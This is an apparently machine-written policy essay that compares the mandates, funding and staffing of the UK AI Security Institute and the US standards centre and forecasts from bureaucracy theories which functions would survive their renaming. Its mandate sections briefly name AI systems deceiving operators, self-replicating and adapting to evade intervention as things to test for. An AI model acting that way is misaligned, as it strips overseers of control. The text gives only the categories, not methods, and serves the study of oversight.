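# The renaming of the UK and US AI safety institutes and what theories of bureaucracy predicted

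## The two institutes as founded, 2023 to 2024

The AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the United States are government bodies that test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Both began in the first days of November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. The British government changed "safety" to "security" in February 2025. The US Department of Commerce removed "safety" from its institute's name in June 2025, and the name changed again in autumn 2026.

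In each case the government kept the existing body and gave it a new declared purpose, a step called mission reinterpretation here. It is hard to tell from outside whether the work changed with the name or the staff carried on as before. Political scientists have two families of theory about which to expect. Organisational-interest theories explain what an agency does by its own tasks, culture, autonomy, reputation and need for support. Political-control theories explain it by the aims and powers of elected leaders and legislatures. To judge which functions of the two bodies survived, and whether either family would have predicted the result, we first need to establish each body's mandate, money and authority before "safety" was removed from its name.

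| Date | UK body | US body |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | |
| September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute (AISI) | US AI Safety Institute |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute (AISI) | |
| June 2025 | | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Autumn 2026 | | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

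"The UK institute" and "the US centre" refer to these two bodies under every name they have had since November 2023. At the start, the UK institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US centre was one level further down, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST was by then more than 120 years old and had its own established ways of working.

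### Models, evaluations and tests before release

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper, acknowledged that the term was contested. It also extended the institute's scope to narrow systems, those built for a single task, if they had a high potential for harm. American documents often use the phrase "dual-use foundation model" for a general-purpose model that could help attackers as well as ordinary users.

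An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what outsiders can make it do. Testers may measure a capability by giving a model a series of hacking exercises and counting how many it solves. They may also test a safeguard by trying to persuade the model to comply with requests it normally refuses. As the department used the term, an evaluation had no pass mark and set no conditions for release, and the department cautioned that it might miss the upper limit of what a model could do.

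In pre-release testing, a developer lets outside testers use a model before the public can. The testers report what they find, and the developer decides whether to change the model and when to release it. This gives the company a chance to repair weak safeguards before release. Governments wanted to do some of the testing themselves, partly because checking whether a model helps with weapons requires sensitive knowledge that private firms do not hold.

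### The British founding paper

Ministers presented the founding paper to Parliament as Command Paper 960 on 2 November 2023, the second day of a summit of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. The science secretary set out the same mandate that day in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023).

The UK institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". This is an unusual aim for a public body because it concerns what the government knows and names no particular harm to prevent. Almost any research on advanced AI could fit it. The department also reserved the right to adjust the institute's activities within that mission, so a later change of emphasis would not by itself have contradicted the founding text.

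Under the mission came three core functions. The institute would develop and run evaluations, carry out foundational research on AI safety, and make it easier for governments, companies, academics and the public to exchange information. The evaluations had four areas:

- *Dual-use capabilities* covered what a model could do for a malicious user, such as help with cyber-crime, with biology or chemistry, with disinformation campaigns or with acquiring weapons.
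- *Societal impacts* covered psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy. The department expected to do part of this work after release, from usage data and reports of incidents.
- *System safety and security* covered attacks on a model's safeguards, from automated attacks on a whole system to close study of a single component, together with research on repairs.
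- *Loss of control* covered the ability to deceive human operators, to replicate without help, or to adapt when people try to intervene. The department added that it might also track how far AI systems could help to build more powerful ones.

Persuasion appears under both of the first two headings, so the categories of misuse and social harm overlapped from the start. Below, misuse testing covers cyber-attacks and chemical or biological weapons, while persuasion and disinformation count as societal-impact work.

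The UK government described the same broad scope in plainer terms in its public announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It promised to test AI before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the "most unlikely but extreme risk" that humanity loses control of AI completely.

The paper also said that the institute was "not a regulator" and would not determine government regulation. It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Instead, it could offer evidence that ministers, regulators and companies were free to use or ignore.

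The paper's statement that "Both AI safety and security are in scope" looks more important now than it can have looked in 2023. The department defined safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. It defined security as protecting AI systems themselves from attackers who might disrupt them, damage them or steal information about them. By those definitions, a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon is a safety problem, while the theft of a model is a security problem. Some readers take "security" in the 2025 name to mean national security, as the name suggests, but security in that sense was mostly classed as safety in the founding paper.

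### The American mandate

The US institute's mandate developed in stages over about a year, rather than being set out in a single document like the British paper. Most of the additions came from the president or his appointees.

The US institute was based on Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden on 30 October 2023 and published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). According to NIST, the order required the agency to write guidelines and benchmarks for evaluating harmful capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the main examples, and to make testing environments available together with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

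The U.S. Department of Commerce published *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) two days after the signature. The institute's listed tasks included developing standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing testing environments in which researchers could evaluate emerging risks and "address known impacts". Commerce also promised to cooperate with similar institutes in allied countries and named the British one.

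The strategic vision of 21 May 2024 was the nearest thing the US institute had to a charter. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, it rested on two premises, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. Its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, to "articulate, demonstrate, and disseminate" its practices, and to support institutions, communities and coordination around it. In practice this meant testing advanced models, issuing guidelines on evaluation and reducing risk, and doing technical research. The risks covered included those to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

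The most exact instructions came last, in a National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024. In it, the White House (2024) made the US centre the government's primary point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release. Within 180 days, the centre was to pursue preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests had to assess whether a model could aid offensive cyber operations, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. In the same period, the centre had to issue guidance for developers, including on how to test whether safeguards work and how to address harassment and impersonation. It also had to develop or recommend ways of measuring general ability in science, mathematics and programming. The centre had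 to report to the president within 270 days and at least once a year after that.

Counted from October, the 180-day deadline fell on 22 April 2025 and the 270-day deadline on 21 July. President Biden's term ended on 20 January, so every deadline the memorandum gave the centre came due under the next administration.

The memorandum also put Commerce, through the centre, in charge of unclassified testing. The National Security Agency would build up classified testing of cyber threats, and the Department of Energy would lead on nuclear risk. Agencies that wanted to use AI for national security would evaluate those systems themselves. Unclassified tests were also to address privacy, discrimination, bias and freedom of expression, but only "as appropriate", which left the amount of such work to whoever ran the programme.

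### Law, money and staff

Neither institute had a statute of its own. Ministers created the UK institute, and Parliament received a paper and a letter but passed no act establishing it or setting out its duties. The US institute's parent, NIST, did have a statutory basis. NIST's second draft of the institute's guidelines on misuse cites the National AI Initiative Act alongside the executive order and the memorandum. A later president could revoke the order and the memorandum without Congress, but not the act.

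In 2024, some of the companies whose models the centre would test wanted it to be harder to abolish. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, records letters sent that July and October asking Congress to give the centre a basis in law. In the October letter, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI argued that legislation would give "much needed certainty" to NIST's role.

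Congress had already funded the US institute, with support from both parties. In January 2024 two Republican and two Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked the appropriators for $10 million. They expected NIST to spend it on specialists in capability evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), a joint research centre and a consortium of outside organisations. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* confirmed that the spending bill for fiscal year 2024 included the sum. But NIST's overall budget was cut by more than 10 percent that year, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which was lobbying for more money and had helped to organise the companies' letters. For fiscal year 2025 the Biden administration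 requested a further $47.7 million to cover both the institute and AI research, standards and testing under the executive order.

The UK institute had much more money than its US counterpart, although published figures disagree on how much. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) gave £100 million until 2030. CSIS, citing its own sources, gave about £50 million, or $65 million, a year. The founding paper fits the CSIS figure better. It describes £100 million as the initial investment in the taskforce and promises to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. On the CSIS figures, the UK institute had six or seven times the US centre's dedicated budget. It also had priority access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network of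 supercomputers.

Staff numbers are less precise. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen people at the US centre and "dozens of researchers" at the UK institute. CSIS put the more established institutes at 20 to 30 staff each but did not give separate figures for the UK and the US. The US centre was small by either estimate, and it would have struggled to carry out the October memorandum without borrowing staff from other agencies.

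The US institute's leadership was more closely tied to the government of the day than the UK institute's. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the British taskforce since June 2023, stayed on as chair of the UK institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce chose Elizabeth Kelly, a member of President Biden's White House team who had helped to design the executive order, to lead the US institute. A White House colleague welcomed her appointment as a way to "advance the President's agenda on AI".

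### Access to models, the consortium and the taskforce

Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model. The UK institute began with promises of access to models before release, which All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* says Prime Minister Rishi Sunak secured from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies had made those promises to the taskforce, and the founding paper said only that the government would "seek" the same access for the institute.

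On 29 August 2024 the US centre announced that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks. The centre planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with the UK institute. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally enforceable. Kelly told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to working with the centre on tests, which would include more companies than the two that signed.

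According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), the centre had completed a pre-deployment test of one new advanced model by the end of October. The centre's tests were voluntary, but Commerce separately used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful systems to report their training plans and the results of their own safety tests.

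The centre also drew on people outside its own staff through the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had about 280 members by October 2024, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon, universities and civil society groups. Its members worked on nine areas of guidance. Several concerned evaluation and red-teaming, but others had little to do with weapons or hacking, such as authenticating digital content, skills for the AI workforce, and how people make sense of AI in different settings.

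The other was an interagency group, Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS, which the centre set up on 20 November 2024 and chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, with the National Security Agency and ten national laboratories taking part through their parent departments. The members were to work together to build new evaluations and assess risks in nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. National security was a large part of the US centre's work while "safety" was still in its name.

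### The eight functions at the end of 2024

The table divides the two mandates into eight functions and gives the text that supports each. The British entries come from the founding paper unless the table cites another source. The American entries draw on documents from the institute's whole first year, so the US baseline reflects its mandate as of late 2024.

| Function | UK institute | US centre |
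|---|---|---|
| Misuse testing | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology: evaluations of help with cyber-crime, biology, chemistry and acquiring weapons | The White House: tests for help with cyber operations and with biological and chemical weapons |
| Loss-of-control and alignment research | Evaluations of deception, self-replication and adapting to intervention; foundational safety research | The White House: tests of "system autonomy" and of models that could build other dangerous models. U.S. Department of Commerce, May 2024: technical research, in general terms |
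| Safeguard testing | Attacks on whole systems and on single safeguards; research on repairs | The White House: guidance on testing whether safeguards work. NIST: joint research with developers on reducing risks |
| Societal-impact work | Evaluations of psychological effects, privacy, persuasion, bias, discrimination and effects on democracy | The White House: bias, privacy and civil rights "as appropriate". ANSI: risks to individual rights. CSIS: a consortium work area on society and technology |
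| Guidelines and standards | No function of its own; support for "greater standardisation" and best practice in evaluation | U.S. Department of Commerce, November 2023: the first task on the list. The White House: guidance for developers within 180 days |
| Access to unreleased models | Company pledges to the taskforce, which the government would seek to extend | NIST: agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House: the role of primary contact for developers |
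| Publication of results | Part of the core function of information exchange: findings to go to the public among others, where appropriate | U.S. Department of Commerce, May 2024: a goal to "disseminate" safety practices. The White House: a yearly report to the president |
| International cooperation | Secretariat for an international scientific report on AI. UK government: partnerships with the US and Singapore | U.S. Department of Commerce, November 2023: work with allied institutes. U.S. Department of Commerce, May 2024: a global network of institutes |

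The two institutes had much in common. Araujo and colleagues grouped both with Japan's institute as a "first wave" of technical government institutions with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They described evaluations as central to all three. The UK and US signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024, and in November the US hosted the first meeting of the international network of institutes. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports pledges at the meeting of $11 million for research on deepfakes and fraud, as well as a joint evaluation of a model in several languages.

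The two institutes differed most clearly on standards. Standards were the first task on the US centre's first list, and were already the business of its parent agency, NIST. The centre's early output fits that role. In July 2024 NIST published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a set of voluntary guidelines for developers. An early British product was Inspect, a software toolkit for running evaluations. Outside observers disagreed about how far the difference went. Araujo and colleagues listed the UK institute's activities as evaluations, research and international coordination, and the US centre's as evaluations and the development and setting of standards. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a comparison by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, listed standard-setting for both. The UK institute's founding paper supports Araujo and colleagues'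 account, since it promises help with standardisation but assigns the institute no standards to write. Guidelines from the US centre after 2025 would therefore continue its original work, while a large British programme of standards would be a change.

Britain committed more firmly to societal-impact work, making it one of four named areas of evaluation. The American commitments were scattered across a memorandum, a strategy and a consortium, and the most explicit of them was qualified by the words "as appropriate". Loss of control also had its own heading in the British paper, while the American memorandum included it in a list of national security tests. The American commitments were weakest on publication. Under the memorandum, the centre had to send test results to developers, other agencies and the president, but did not have to show them to anyone else.

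Both institutes' mandates had critics before either institute was renamed. Araujo and colleagues recorded complaints that the institutes were too specialised and might neglect either innovation and national competitiveness or fairness and bias. Other critics thought the institutes duplicated the work of existing standards bodies or were too close to the companies whose models they tested.

### What would count as a change

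Each of the eight functions can have one of five outcomes after a renaming. A function counts as *kept* if the body continues the work at about the old scale, as shown by output or a working agreement from after the change and no large cut in staff or money. It counts as *expanded* if the body puts more staff or money into the work, signs wider agreements, or publishes work on more models or risks. It counts as *narrowed* if the work continues but covers less, for instance when evaluations continue for cyber-attacks but stop for discrimination. Identifying this requires comparing the work's content before and after, because the number of publications may not fall.

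*Moved* means that another public body has taken over the work. Showing this requires a named body with staff or a budget for the task, since a closure may be politely described as a transfer. *Dropped* means that the work has stopped and no other public body has taken it up. This is the hardest outcome to establish, especially in the US, where a test can end in a confidential report and leave no public trace. A gap in publications is weak evidence on its own, while a disbanded team, a lapsed agreement or a withdrawn document is much stronger.

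In all five cases, staff, money, agreements and published work are stronger evidence than official wording. Ministers and secretaries choose their words to signal a break with their predecessors or to reassure people that nothing has changed, and either message can be wrong about what the staff are doing.

A new name, a new mission statement and a change in work are separate events. A minister can change a name quickly. A mission statement is also only words, but staff use it to decide what to propose, and outsiders use it to decide what to ask for, so it may slowly alter the work. The work depends on specialists, computers, stocks of test questions and developers' trust, all of which take months or years to build and can outlast a change of name.

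In the first year and a half of the two bodies, names and duties did not always change together. When the British taskforce added "frontier" to its name in September 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported no change in its duties. Two months later its name, mission and work all changed. The new institute kept the taskforce's research team, chair and safety evaluations, while the science department took over finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities. In the US, the memorandum of October 2024 gave the institute new tests to run, new guidance to write and a yearly report to the president, but did not change its name.

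## What theories of organisational interest implied at the end of 2024

When a government gives an agency a new purpose, its staff still have skills, careers and outside supporters tied to the old one. Theories of organisational interest use these attachments to explain which tasks survive. The main theories were published long before 2025, so one can work out what they implied for the two AI institutes at the end of 2024.

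This forecast was written in December 2026, so it is a reconstruction after the event. To limit hindsight, it uses only theories published before 1 January 2025 and facts from before that date. This excludes the new names, the speeches that accompanied them and all later work. Donald Trump had won the presidential election in November 2024, so a change of course in Washington was likely, but its direction for the US institute was unclear. The forecast therefore concerns which tasks each body would defend, and which it would let go, if its government gave it a new purpose. Hindsight can still affect the choice of theories and which facts to stress, so each prediction below comes with an observation that would count against it.

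### Which tasks the staff thought central

*Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (Halperin, Clapp and Kanter), which Morton Halperin first published in 1974, argues that government agencies have their own interests to preserve and promote. The most important is organisational essence, which *Henry Kissinger, Bureaucratic Politics, and the 1973 War* (Ahne and McBrien, 2012) describes as the dominant view within an organisation of its missions and capabilities. An agency usually contains several professions, and its essence is the view of whichever group holds the senior posts.

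Members of that group fight hardest for the tasks and equipment that serve the essence. They care much less about other tasks and may even try to get rid of one that is growing, because it brings in newcomers with different skills who could eventually run the organisation.

After the Second World War, US Army generals supported turning the Army's air arm into a separate air force, which came into being in 1947. The air arm had more than two million people at its wartime peak, so a theory that agencies always seek to grow would predict that the generals would try to keep it. Senior ground officers feared that flyers would otherwise dominate the Army and change its idea of its own job. The new air force soon had an essence too. In 1960 the bomber generals who led it still put their faith in manned aircraft, although missiles were arriving.

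Officials can defend their organisation's essence and still lose it. Ahne and McBrien describe how the State Department under William Rogers regarded negotiation between Egypt and Israel as its business in the early 1970s. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, had President Nixon's confidence, which Rogers lacked, and used a secret channel to Cairo to stall the department's efforts.

Inferring an agency's essence from the tasks it defended is circular, because the theory can then never be proved wrong. For the two institutes, the evidence has to come from who worked there and what they did before 2025.

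The UK institute's senior researchers came largely from AI companies and universities. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had worked on governance at OpenAI. Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist from Oxford, led research on societal impacts. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at the US centre, had led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, and had then founded a non-profit to research the same problem. These researchers had chosen their careers partly out of concern about losing control of AI.

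The two institutes' joint work supports the same conclusion. In November and December 2024 they published results from pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both sets of tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the Anthropic tests also covered safeguards. Neither set covered discrimination or effects on democracy.

This evidence suggests that the essence of both bodies was expert testing of dangerous capabilities, closely followed by loss-of-control research. Halperin and colleagues' argument implies that staff would defend misuse testing, safeguard testing and loss-of-control research. They would also defend access to unreleased models, because they could not do the tests without it. Halperin and Graham Allison wrote in 1972, as quoted in an E-International Relations essay, that an organisation's health depends partly on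 "securing the necessary capabilities". Societal-impact work was more vulnerable, especially in the US, where it had little beyond scattered commitments on paper. In Britain it had a research director and a team.

After fourteen months, the institutes may not have developed much of an essence. The Army and the State Department had generations of career officers who could not easily take their skills elsewhere, whereas a researcher at either institute could return to a company for much higher pay. Halperin's cases would suggest that staff would resist a minister who attacked their central tasks, but these researchers might resign instead, and the work could shrink without opposition.

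### Which tasks made enemies

Wilson (1989) also began from tasks. In *Bureaucracy*, he argued that each agency builds its culture around its critical tasks, those its front-line staff must do well for the agency to cope with its main problem. He distinguished the "operators" who do the basic work, the "managers" who shield them from political turbulence, and the "executives" who head the agency and guard its turf and autonomy (The Regulatory Review, *Bureaucratic Breakdown*, 2012).

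Autonomy in this sense means having a job that few others claim and few people oppose. Wilson thought that executives often prefer it to growth. His best-known example is J. Edgar Hoover, who kept the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) out of drug enforcement and for years resisted taking on organised crime, although both would have brought more money and agents. Hoover feared that drug work would corrupt his agents and that new duties would weaken the bureau's focus. The attorney general gave the FBI shared responsibility for drug cases only in 1982, ten years after Hoover's death.

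Wilson used such cases to advise executives who want autonomy. He told them to look for tasks that nobody else performs and to fight organisations that try to take over their agency's tasks. He also told them to avoid tasks far from the core mission, be wary of joint ventures, and stay away from work that creates hostile or divided constituencies. Finally, he warned them against repeating whatever once caused the agency a public disaster.

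Testing unreleased models suited the institutes by almost every criterion in these theories. Almost no other public body could do it, and the memorandum of October 2024 had already divided the American work between agencies. Few people opposed the testing in principle. A company might dislike a particular finding, but it also got free expert advice before release.

These theories implied that societal-impact work was a poor choice for the institutes. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office already had a claim to privacy, the Equality and Human Rights Commission to discrimination, and Ofcom to online content. In the US, the work faced open opposition. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's executive order and accused it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Civil society groups, meanwhile, wanted more work on fairness and bias. Any finding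 about a model's political slant would have pleased one side and angered the other, and Wilson advised executives to avoid such divided constituencies.

His advice also counts, less strongly, against three other functions. Other organisations were already working on standards, and critics had complained of duplication. International cooperation is almost by definition a joint venture, and the governments in the network of institutes wanted different things from it. Publication was risky because if an institute reported that a named model had shown no serious problem, and someone then used the model in an attack, the report would be a lasting embarrassment. The UK institute's refusal to certify any system as safe reduced that risk but did not remove it.

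It is less clear what these theories implied for loss-of-control research. Nobody else in government was doing much of it, which was a reason to keep it. But some outsiders regarded the subject as speculative, and an executive with few allies might have preferred to talk about hacking.

### Which audiences valued the work

An agency with no legal powers depends on its reputation. Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held across "a network of multiple audiences". Different audiences may judge the agency by its results, the quality of its science, whether it follows proper procedure, or whether it protects the people it should. An action that raises the agency's standing with one audience can damage it with another.

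Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) is a long case study of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In September 1960 a drug company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the US. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. She had still not approved it in late 1961, when doctors in Europe and Australia linked it to severe birth defects. Newspapers told her story in July 1962, and the FDA became famous as a protector of the public. That October Congress required companies to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Drug companies and some doctors kept complaining of delay, but the FDA now had a public audience that it could not risk disappointing.

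Neither AI institute could refuse a product as Kelsey did at the FDA, so each relied more heavily on its reputation than the FDA did, and on fewer audiences. Carpenter's theory has a weakness as a forecasting tool, because with enough audiences, any decision can be explained afterwards by finding an audience it pleased. Forecasters can avoid this by ranking the audiences beforehand by what each could withhold from the institute.

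The institutes depended most on developers, which gave them access voluntarily, so an institute that lost their trust would have had nothing new to test. They depended next on security agencies, which held the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen was dangerous. Several of these agencies already sat on the US centre's taskforce.

Independent researchers had less to withhold, but the institutes needed to recruit some of them and needed researchers to take the results seriously. Civil society groups belonged to the American consortium and could criticise, but they controlled nothing the tests required. Ministers and legislators controlled the funding, and theories of political control deal with them separately.

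This ranking favours misuse testing, which both developers and security agencies valued, and safeguard testing, which helped developers repair their products. It implies that executives would protect continued access most carefully. The warmest supporters of societal-impact work are in the weakest position under this ranking.

The ranking implies that an institute that wanted to please all three audiences would go on publishing methods but say less about particular products. Researchers would value open methods, software and data, and publishing them would do developers little harm. Detailed results on a named model could embarrass its developer or help an attacker.

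### When the founding goal goes

The three theories so far concern single tasks. David Sills asked what happens to a whole organisation that has lost its original purpose. His book *The Volunteers* (1957) studied the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American polio charity that Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938. *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, published in e-Volunteerism, describes the charity's thousands of volunteers and the problem of what would happen to their energy once the job was done.

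The Salk vaccine proved effective in 1955. The foundation could then close or take up a new goal, which sociologists call goal succession. It had money-raising methods, local branches and a devoted membership, all of which were useful for more than fighting polio. According to *March of Dimes begins* (Vigue, 2022), the foundation turned in 1958 to birth defects, premature birth and infant mortality, and officially took the name March of Dimes in 1979. Sills had published before the foundation took up these causes, so he did not know the outcome.

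Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission* reports that the foundation first broadened its mission and lost donations, volunteers and public support. It recovered after it narrowed the mission to birth defects. Volunteers who had fought one disease would apparently accept another specific cause affecting children, but a general health programme did not keep them.

Two differences weaken the comparison with the AI institutes. The polio charity had achieved its goal, whereas nobody thought in 2024 that AI was safe. The charity's leaders could also choose its next goal, while ministers could choose one for the institutes. But in both cases, the means of doing the work can outlast the reason for it. By the end of 2024 the institutes had testing software, sets of questions, agreements with developers and, in Britain, a great deal of computing power. A government could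 use all of these for work on crime, war or trade as well as safety.

Goal succession implies that both bodies would survive in some form and could most easily adopt a new purpose close to their existing tests. It also gives some reason to expect a narrower scope. It implies little about any single function, and I give it less weight than the other theories.

### The institute and its host

Neither institute was a free-standing agency, although the discussion so far has treated them that way. Drezner (2000), in *Ideas, Bureaucratic Politics, and the Crafting of Foreign Policy*, examined how placement affects a new body with a strong founding idea. He called a body insulated if it controls its own staff, budget and promotions, and embedded if it sits inside a larger organisation and depends on it for all three.

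Insulation lets the head of a new body recruit believers and build a culture around the founding idea, which makes the idea more likely to outlast its political sponsors. But an insulated body has less influence, because other agencies treat it as a rival. An embedded body has to take staff who may not share its aims, and its superiors can deny it money or information. Drezner expected embedded bodies to lose their founding mission more often, but to spread their ideas further when they survived.

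Drezner compared the Peace Corps with the State Department's human rights bureau. President Kennedy kept the Peace Corps out of the existing foreign aid agency. It had its own budget line and recruited outside the Foreign Service, and its volunteers increased from 750 in 1961 to 15,556 in 1966. The human rights bureau began with about 20 people, all from the Foreign Service except its political appointees, and the Foreign Service had its own settled habits. Drezner offered the comparison as a first test of plausibility, which is the most that two cases can provide.

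By these criteria the US centre was clearly embedded. NIST had about 3,400 employees, who worked mainly on measurement and standards. They had an interest in guidelines, reliable testing methods and the goodwill of the industries that voluntarily used their measurements, but no comparable interest in theories about whether a future AI system might deceive its operators. After NIST's budget was cut in 2024, its managers also had reason to protect its older laboratories from any dispute over AI.

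So the interests of the centre and its host, NIST, overlapped but were not identical. Testers at the centre might see written guidance as a distraction, while for NIST it was the most familiar part of the job. NIST could also accept losing a controversial task more easily than the staff who performed it. The Army's willingness to give up its flyers suggests that a host may even be glad to see a fast-growing unit leave, although the centre, with around a dozen staff, was too small to threaten anyone in 2024.

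The UK institute was also formally part of a department but was closer to Drezner's insulated type. It had its own leadership and ample money. Its host, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was created only in February 2023 and had no long-established professional culture to impose on it. The department also had a wider interest in economic growth and in good relations with technology companies, so its officials had a reason to avoid public arguments with developers. Drezner's argument implies that the UK institute would keep more of its founding mission than the US institute.

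### The predictions

The theories agree about misuse testing, safeguard testing, access and societal-impact work. They disagree about the rest, where the forecast depends on which consideration gets priority.

The staff's own convictions favoured keeping loss-of-control research, while doubts about its usefulness to outsiders counted against it. The likely outcome depended on where each institute sat in government. British researchers had the money and independence to continue, while their American counterparts would find it easier to defend tests with measurable results than open-ended research. The American institute had good reason to keep writing guidelines, even though many other bodies did so, because this work was central to its host agency's mission. Wilson's view that agencies are wary of joint ventures counted against international cooperation, but Britain had an interest in keeping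 the reputation it gained by hosting the first summit at Bletchley Park. The likeliest compromise was technical work with a few close partners.

| Function | Prediction | Reason | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse testing | Kept or expanded in both | Central to the staff; valued by developers and security agencies; few enemies | Either body cuts its testers heavily, or another agency takes over the work |
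| Loss-of-control and alignment research | Kept in the UK; narrowed in the US to measurable tests | Staff cared about it in both, but NIST's essence gave it little protection | The UK institute disbands its team, or the US centre starts a broad research programme |
| Safeguard testing | Kept in both | Same skills as misuse testing; helps developers repair models | Safeguard tests stop while misuse tests continue |
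| Societal-impact work | Narrowed in both, further in the US | Few of the senior staff, rival bodies, divided constituencies and weak supporters | Either body continues work on bias, discrimination and democracy at the old scale |
| Guidelines and standards | Kept in the US; still a minor activity in the UK | Measurement and standards are NIST's essence; the UK institute had no such duty | The US centre stops issuing guidance, or the UK institute starts a large standards programme |
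| Access to unreleased models | Kept or expanded in both | No central task is possible without it | Either body lets a major developer's agreement lapse without trying to replace it |
| Publication of results | Narrowed in both: methods still open, less detail on named models | Researchers value openness; developers and security agencies can withhold more | Either body publishes fuller results on more named models than in 2024 |
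| International cooperation | Narrowed in both to technical work with close partners | Joint ventures cost autonomy, but shared tests save effort and support the UK's reputation | The network takes on broader tasks with both bodies' support, or the UK and US stop testing together |

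## What theories of political control implied at the end of 2024

Theories of political control explain an agency's work by what elected leaders want from it and who can stop them. In July 2024, Keir Starmer's Labour Party had defeated the Conservatives, who founded the UK institute. In the US, Donald Trump was due to take office on 20 January 2025 with Republican majorities in both houses of Congress. Like the organisational forecast, this one uses only theories and facts from before 1 January 2025.

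### Appointments, budgets, reorganisation and orders

A leader who wants an agency to behave differently can change its head, its budget, its place in government or its instructions. A new head decides what the staff work on. Budget changes can shrink one programme and expand another without a policy announcement. Reorganisation can give a unit a new superior, merge it with another or close it. Officials can also be given new instructions through an executive order or, in Britain, a minister's decision.

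In *The Politicized Presidency* (1985), the American political scientist Terry Moe explained why presidents use these tools so heavily. Voters hold a president responsible for almost everything the government does, yet most agencies follow laws and routines that predate that president. Presidents therefore value what Moe called responsive competence, or skill in serving their own programme, above neutral competence, the skill of career officials who would serve any president equally well. Since presidents can rarely redesign an agency, they politicise it by appointing loyal people or centralise by moving its decisions into the White House.

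Moe's critics doubt that presidents have to choose between responsiveness and neutral competence. On one account, the Bureau of the Budget served Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman closely and kept its neutral competence. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency*, argued that patronage drives many appointments, and that filling an agency with appointees can make it harder to control. Committed specialists also become demoralised when the White House centralises the interesting decisions. This would be a serious problem at the two AI institutes, whose researchers could easily return to industry.

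On 5 December 2024, before the Senate had confirmed a commerce secretary, Trump named David Sacks, a technology investor, as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a step that fits Moe's account. The head of the US centre was not a Senate-confirmed official either, so the new administration could replace her at once.

### Binding an agency to its founders

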